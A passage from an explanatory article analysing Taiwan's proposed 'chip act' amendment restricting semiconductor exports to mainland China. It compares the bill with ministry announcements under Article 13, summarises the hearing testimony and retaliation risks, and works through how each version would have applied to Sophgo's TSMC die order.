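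- specified integrated circuits
- key materials for semiconductor wafers
- components
- manufacturing equipment

It would also cover countries, companies, organisations and individuals that China controls or directs, or that help it evade the rules. The ministry would publish a list of them. A trading company in Singapore could be listed because of who it works for, even if it had no link to any weapons programme.

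Under Article 27-3, anyone who breaks Article 13-2 would face up to ten years in prison, and the court could add a fine of between NT$5 million and NT$10 million (about US$160,000 to US$320,000). The same penalties would apply to anyone who gets the goods to China indirectly, for example by shipping them through a third country or reselling them. The court would also confiscate the proceeds.

The maximum sentence matters even in minor cases, because Taiwan's criminal code lets a defendant pay instead of serving a sentence of six months or less only if the offence carries a maximum of five years or less. The defendants in the Hsinchu recruitment case had this option. An exporter convicted under Article 27 could also have it, but not one convicted under Article 27-3, who might still be able to do community service instead.

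The word "specified" is vague. Liu Meng-chun, who heads a research division at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research (CIER), a think tank in Taipei, expected the ministry to choose high-end chips, which he estimated at about a quarter of all types, and to restrict them for particular uses. He saw little point in controlling older chips that China already makes. According to 許, Liu also thought Taiwan would not ban chip exports to China altogether.

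The bill covers much more than AI chips. If the ministry specified a cleaning solvent as a key material, a supplier that shipped it without permission to any plant in mainland China could face prison, whereas today it risks at most an administrative penalty. This would apply even if the buyer were Taiwanese, since TSMC has a plant in Nanjing and its Taiwanese competitor UMC has one in Xiamen.

### What the ministry can do without a new law

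The International Trade Administration showed little enthusiasm for the bill. According to 許, the agency said that Article 13 already let the ministry announce controlled goods and restricted areas, and that the ministry was studying how to use this power for advanced semiconductors. It added that it respected the legislators' right to propose amendments.

| | Extending the lists under Article 13 | The bill |
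|---|---|---|
| Legal step | Announcement by the ministry | Vote in the legislature, then action by the ministry |
| Goods | High-end chips and AI servers first, machine tools reportedly later | Specified chips, wafer materials, components and equipment |
| Where the rule applies | Normally all destinations, with a crime only for restricted areas | Mainland China and listed parties that act for it |
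| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Ten years |
| Fine | Up to NT$3 million | NT$5 million to NT$10 million, in addition to prison |
| Indirect shipment to China | Prosecutors must show that China was the real destination | The same penalties as for direct shipment |

An announcement is quicker and easier to change than a statute. If Washington raises its performance threshold, the ministry can follow within weeks, whereas the legislature would have to amend a threshold written into a statute. But a later minister could withdraw the control just as quickly, perhaps under pressure from exporters or Beijing.

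Controlling products also burdens legitimate trade more than listing companies does. Once a product is on Taiwan's ordinary control list, its exporter needs a permit for every destination unless the ministry makes an exception. A server maker would need one to ship to Texas as well as to Shanghai. This would mean a lot of paperwork for an industry that mainly serves American customers, although a company with an approved compliance programme can cover its regular trade with a three-year permit.

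The same paperwork makes diversion harder. The Keelung defendants allegedly sent servers to China through Indonesia and Japan. With AI servers on the control list, they would have had to name an end user in those countries before each shipment left Taiwan. The bill would require permission only for China and the listed parties, so a server declared for an ordinary company in Japan could leave without a permit. Smugglers would face longer sentences under the bill if they were caught. In July the legislature's legal bureau recommended that controls apply at an earlier point to prevent such detours, 許 reports.

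### The arguments at the hearing

The legislature's economics committee called the bill the "chip act" at its hearing. TSMC sent three representatives, none of whom spoke, according to 許. Chung, who chaired the meeting, apologised because companies in the Hsinchu science park, where much of Taiwan's chip industry is based, had received the invitation too late to give their views. Lawyers therefore made most of the objections on behalf of business, and the hearing produced little evidence of what either version would cost a chipmaker.

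Several lawyers and scholars thought that the bill duplicated powers the ministry already had. Ching-Fu Lin, the law professor, supported tighter controls but wanted to put them into Article 13 instead of creating a parallel system. This criticism of Article 13-2 is fair, because a company that shipped an etcher to China without permission would break both the old rule and the new one, which carry different maximum sentences. The criticism is weaker against Article 27-3, because the ministry can add chips to a list but can't raise a maximum sentence set by statute.

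The lawyer Tseng Hao-wei said that many exporters don't know whether a foreign customer will pass the goods on, and that the law should treat them differently from those who do know. Kuan Yu-cheng, another lawyer, made the same point about companies deceived by their customers, and thought it especially important in criminal cases. Taiwan's criminal code already partly addresses this concern, because it punishes only intentional acts unless a statute provides otherwise. A manager who honestly believed a customer's false statement should therefore not go to prison under either version. But intent includes foreseeing a result and accepting it, so a manager who ignored obvious signs could still be convicted. Even an innocent manager might spend months under investigation before a court cleared them. The bill's sponsors could reduce these risks by defining the checks that an exporter must make,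 so that honest companies know when they have done enough.

Small companies are less able to make such checks. Kuan said that most Taiwanese firms are not large, and that tracing where a customer's customer sends the chips is very hard for them and adds to the cost of each sale. The ministry told the committee that small and medium-sized companies often have no internal compliance programme and struggle to recognise suspicious deals. Companies without a programme would not qualify for the three-year permit that makes the system manageable for large exporters. The lawyer Cheng Yu-fan asked what remedy a company would have if officials penalised it at the point of export, since an order worth US$2 million or US$3 million can decide whether a small firm survives.

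A high performance threshold would spare most of these firms, because few of them sell AI processors. But some do, and the Keelung prosecutors say a small dealer bought all 130 servers. Exempting small companies would encourage others to use them as fronts. It would make more sense to keep the list of goods short and give small exporters quick answers about particular customers, as the authorities can already do when they warn a company about a buyer.

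Lin thought that the fines were too small and should depend on the value of the goods, as the maximum American penalty does. He mentioned a case in which a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered about US$2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, 許 reports. Even the bill's highest fine, roughly US$316,000, is tiny beside that order:

$316,000 ÷ $2.5 billion = about 0.013 per cent

Wang Kuo-chen, a researcher at CIER, also favoured heavier penalties, as long as they were proportionate to the offence. Confiscation partly addresses Lin's complaint, because smugglers who lose their proceeds and also pay a fine end up worse off than when they started. But the criminal code already provides for confiscating the proceeds of crime, so the ministry's version would also allow confiscation by making the export a crime.

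Lin also criticised the bill for covering only goods. He doubts that the ministry has the power to control software and intangible technology. If he is right, the February additions are vulnerable, because the process technology for gate-all-around transistors consists largely of knowledge. Neither the bill nor a new announcement would solve the problem, and Taiwan would need an amendment that neither version contains. Article 5.2 of the ART calls for "necessary legal reforms", which seems to imply that such an amendment is needed.

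The ministry raised a related problem, the remote use of foreign data centres, which the November BIS rule targets. No chips enter China in such cases, while Taiwan's plan, as the ministry described it, mainly covers physical goods that people try to send there.

### The risk of retaliation

The June report warned that stricter controls could bring a rebuke from Beijing. Wang told the hearing that Taiwan need not fear economic coercion. China could restrict rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, but he argued that its earlier bans had a limited effect because Chinese provinces depend on rare earth exports. China also no longer buys many Taiwanese farm products, so it has few left to cut off.

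He may be too confident about rare earths. China's export restrictions in 2025 forced several foreign carmakers to interrupt production, even though Chinese mines and refineries also lost sales. Taiwan's electronics industry could still be at risk even if retaliation were expensive for both sides.

Wang was more cautious about Taiwanese companies with operations in China, which he said should watch for Chinese national security reviews and blocking orders. A blocking order forbids companies to comply with a foreign law that Beijing regards as illegitimate. Under such an order, a Taiwanese manufacturer with factories on both sides of the strait could break Chinese law by refusing a sale that Taiwanese law prohibits.

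China's response to the listing of Huawei and SMIC was comparatively mild and spared Taiwan's chip companies. Controls on all Chinese buyers would affect many more companies than that listing did, but US rules already require a licence for the most powerful chips, which would reduce the additional losses. Beijing might object more strongly to the bill, which would name mainland China in a statute, than to a technical announcement that treats China as one of four destinations of concern.

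Taiwan would also bear some of these costs for an uncertain benefit. Liu called the bill a declaration of policy in response to American concerns, and doubted that Taiwan could fully enforce it in an industry with factories in so many countries. Wang thought the controls were worth continuing because China's computing power was a year behind, a gap he attributed to its chip technology being five to ten years behind. The two views are compatible, since controls that smugglers sometimes evade can still make chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

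### Sophgo's order under each version

If either measure had been in force when Sophgo ordered its dies from TSMC, whether TSMC needed a permit would not have depended on its knowing about Huawei. A rule on chips for all of mainland China applies to Sophgo because it is a Chinese buyer.

The ministry's version would have covered the dies if it had copied the American test for AI processors. That test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A result of 4,800 or more puts the chip in the most tightly controlled group. Published figures for the 910B vary, but a common one is 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

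320 × 16 = 5,120

A slower version would probably still have qualified. Since October 2023 the United States has also applied the strictest control to chips with a result of at least 1,600 if they reach 5.92 for each square millimetre of silicon. For the 910B's die, that comes to

5,120 ÷ 666 = about 7.7

TSMC would still have relied on Sophgo for the die's speed. If Sophgo had given a speed below the threshold, TSMC would have seen no need for a permit, unless the ministry had also copied the American presumption that an advanced chip is an AI processor. The ministry has not said whether it would. The alignment promised in the ART seems to include the presumption, but the presumption can delay shipments. After the November rule took effect, TSMC reportedly held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly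 pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

Under the bill, whether TSMC needed permission to make Sophgo's chip would have depended on how the ministry specified the controlled circuits. If the ministry had specified features a foundry can verify for itself, such as the manufacturing process and die size, TSMC would have needed permission for a large 7-nanometre die even if Sophgo had lied about the chip's speed. If it had specified only a level of performance, a customer could have evaded the control by lying about performance, as it could under the American test without its presumption.

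The bill's other provisions would have added little. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and its dies reportedly went to China for packaging, so nobody had to disguise the destination. The list of parties acting for China would have helped only if officials had already suspected the buyer. TSMC's staff could not have faced the ten years in prison if Sophgo had deceived them, and Sophgo's managers would have been in China, where Taiwanese prosecutors could hardly reach them.

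Officials can grant a permit as well as refuse it, so the purpose of the control would have mattered as much as the list of goods. Sophgo could have applied as a genuine designer of AI chips and promised to use the dies in its own products. An official who looked only for a risk of weapons proliferation might well have approved the order. An official applying the national security standard in the ART could have refused it simply because it would give China a large number of AI processors.

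### What was in force in early December 2026

Of the measures Taiwan adopted or proposed in 2026, only the February additions to the goods list and the regular updates to the entity list were clearly in force. By early December, the ministry had not announced any controls on AI chips or servers, or any designation of mainland China as a restricted area for them. Commenting on the new American rule on 17 November, the ministry promised to keep exchanging views with Washington and to help companies follow US regulations, but it introduced no matching Taiwanese rule, according to UDN.

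There was also no public sign that the bill had become law after its hearing. The ART had been signed but was still not in effect, and under Cheng's timetable legislators would receive it in early 2027 at the earliest.
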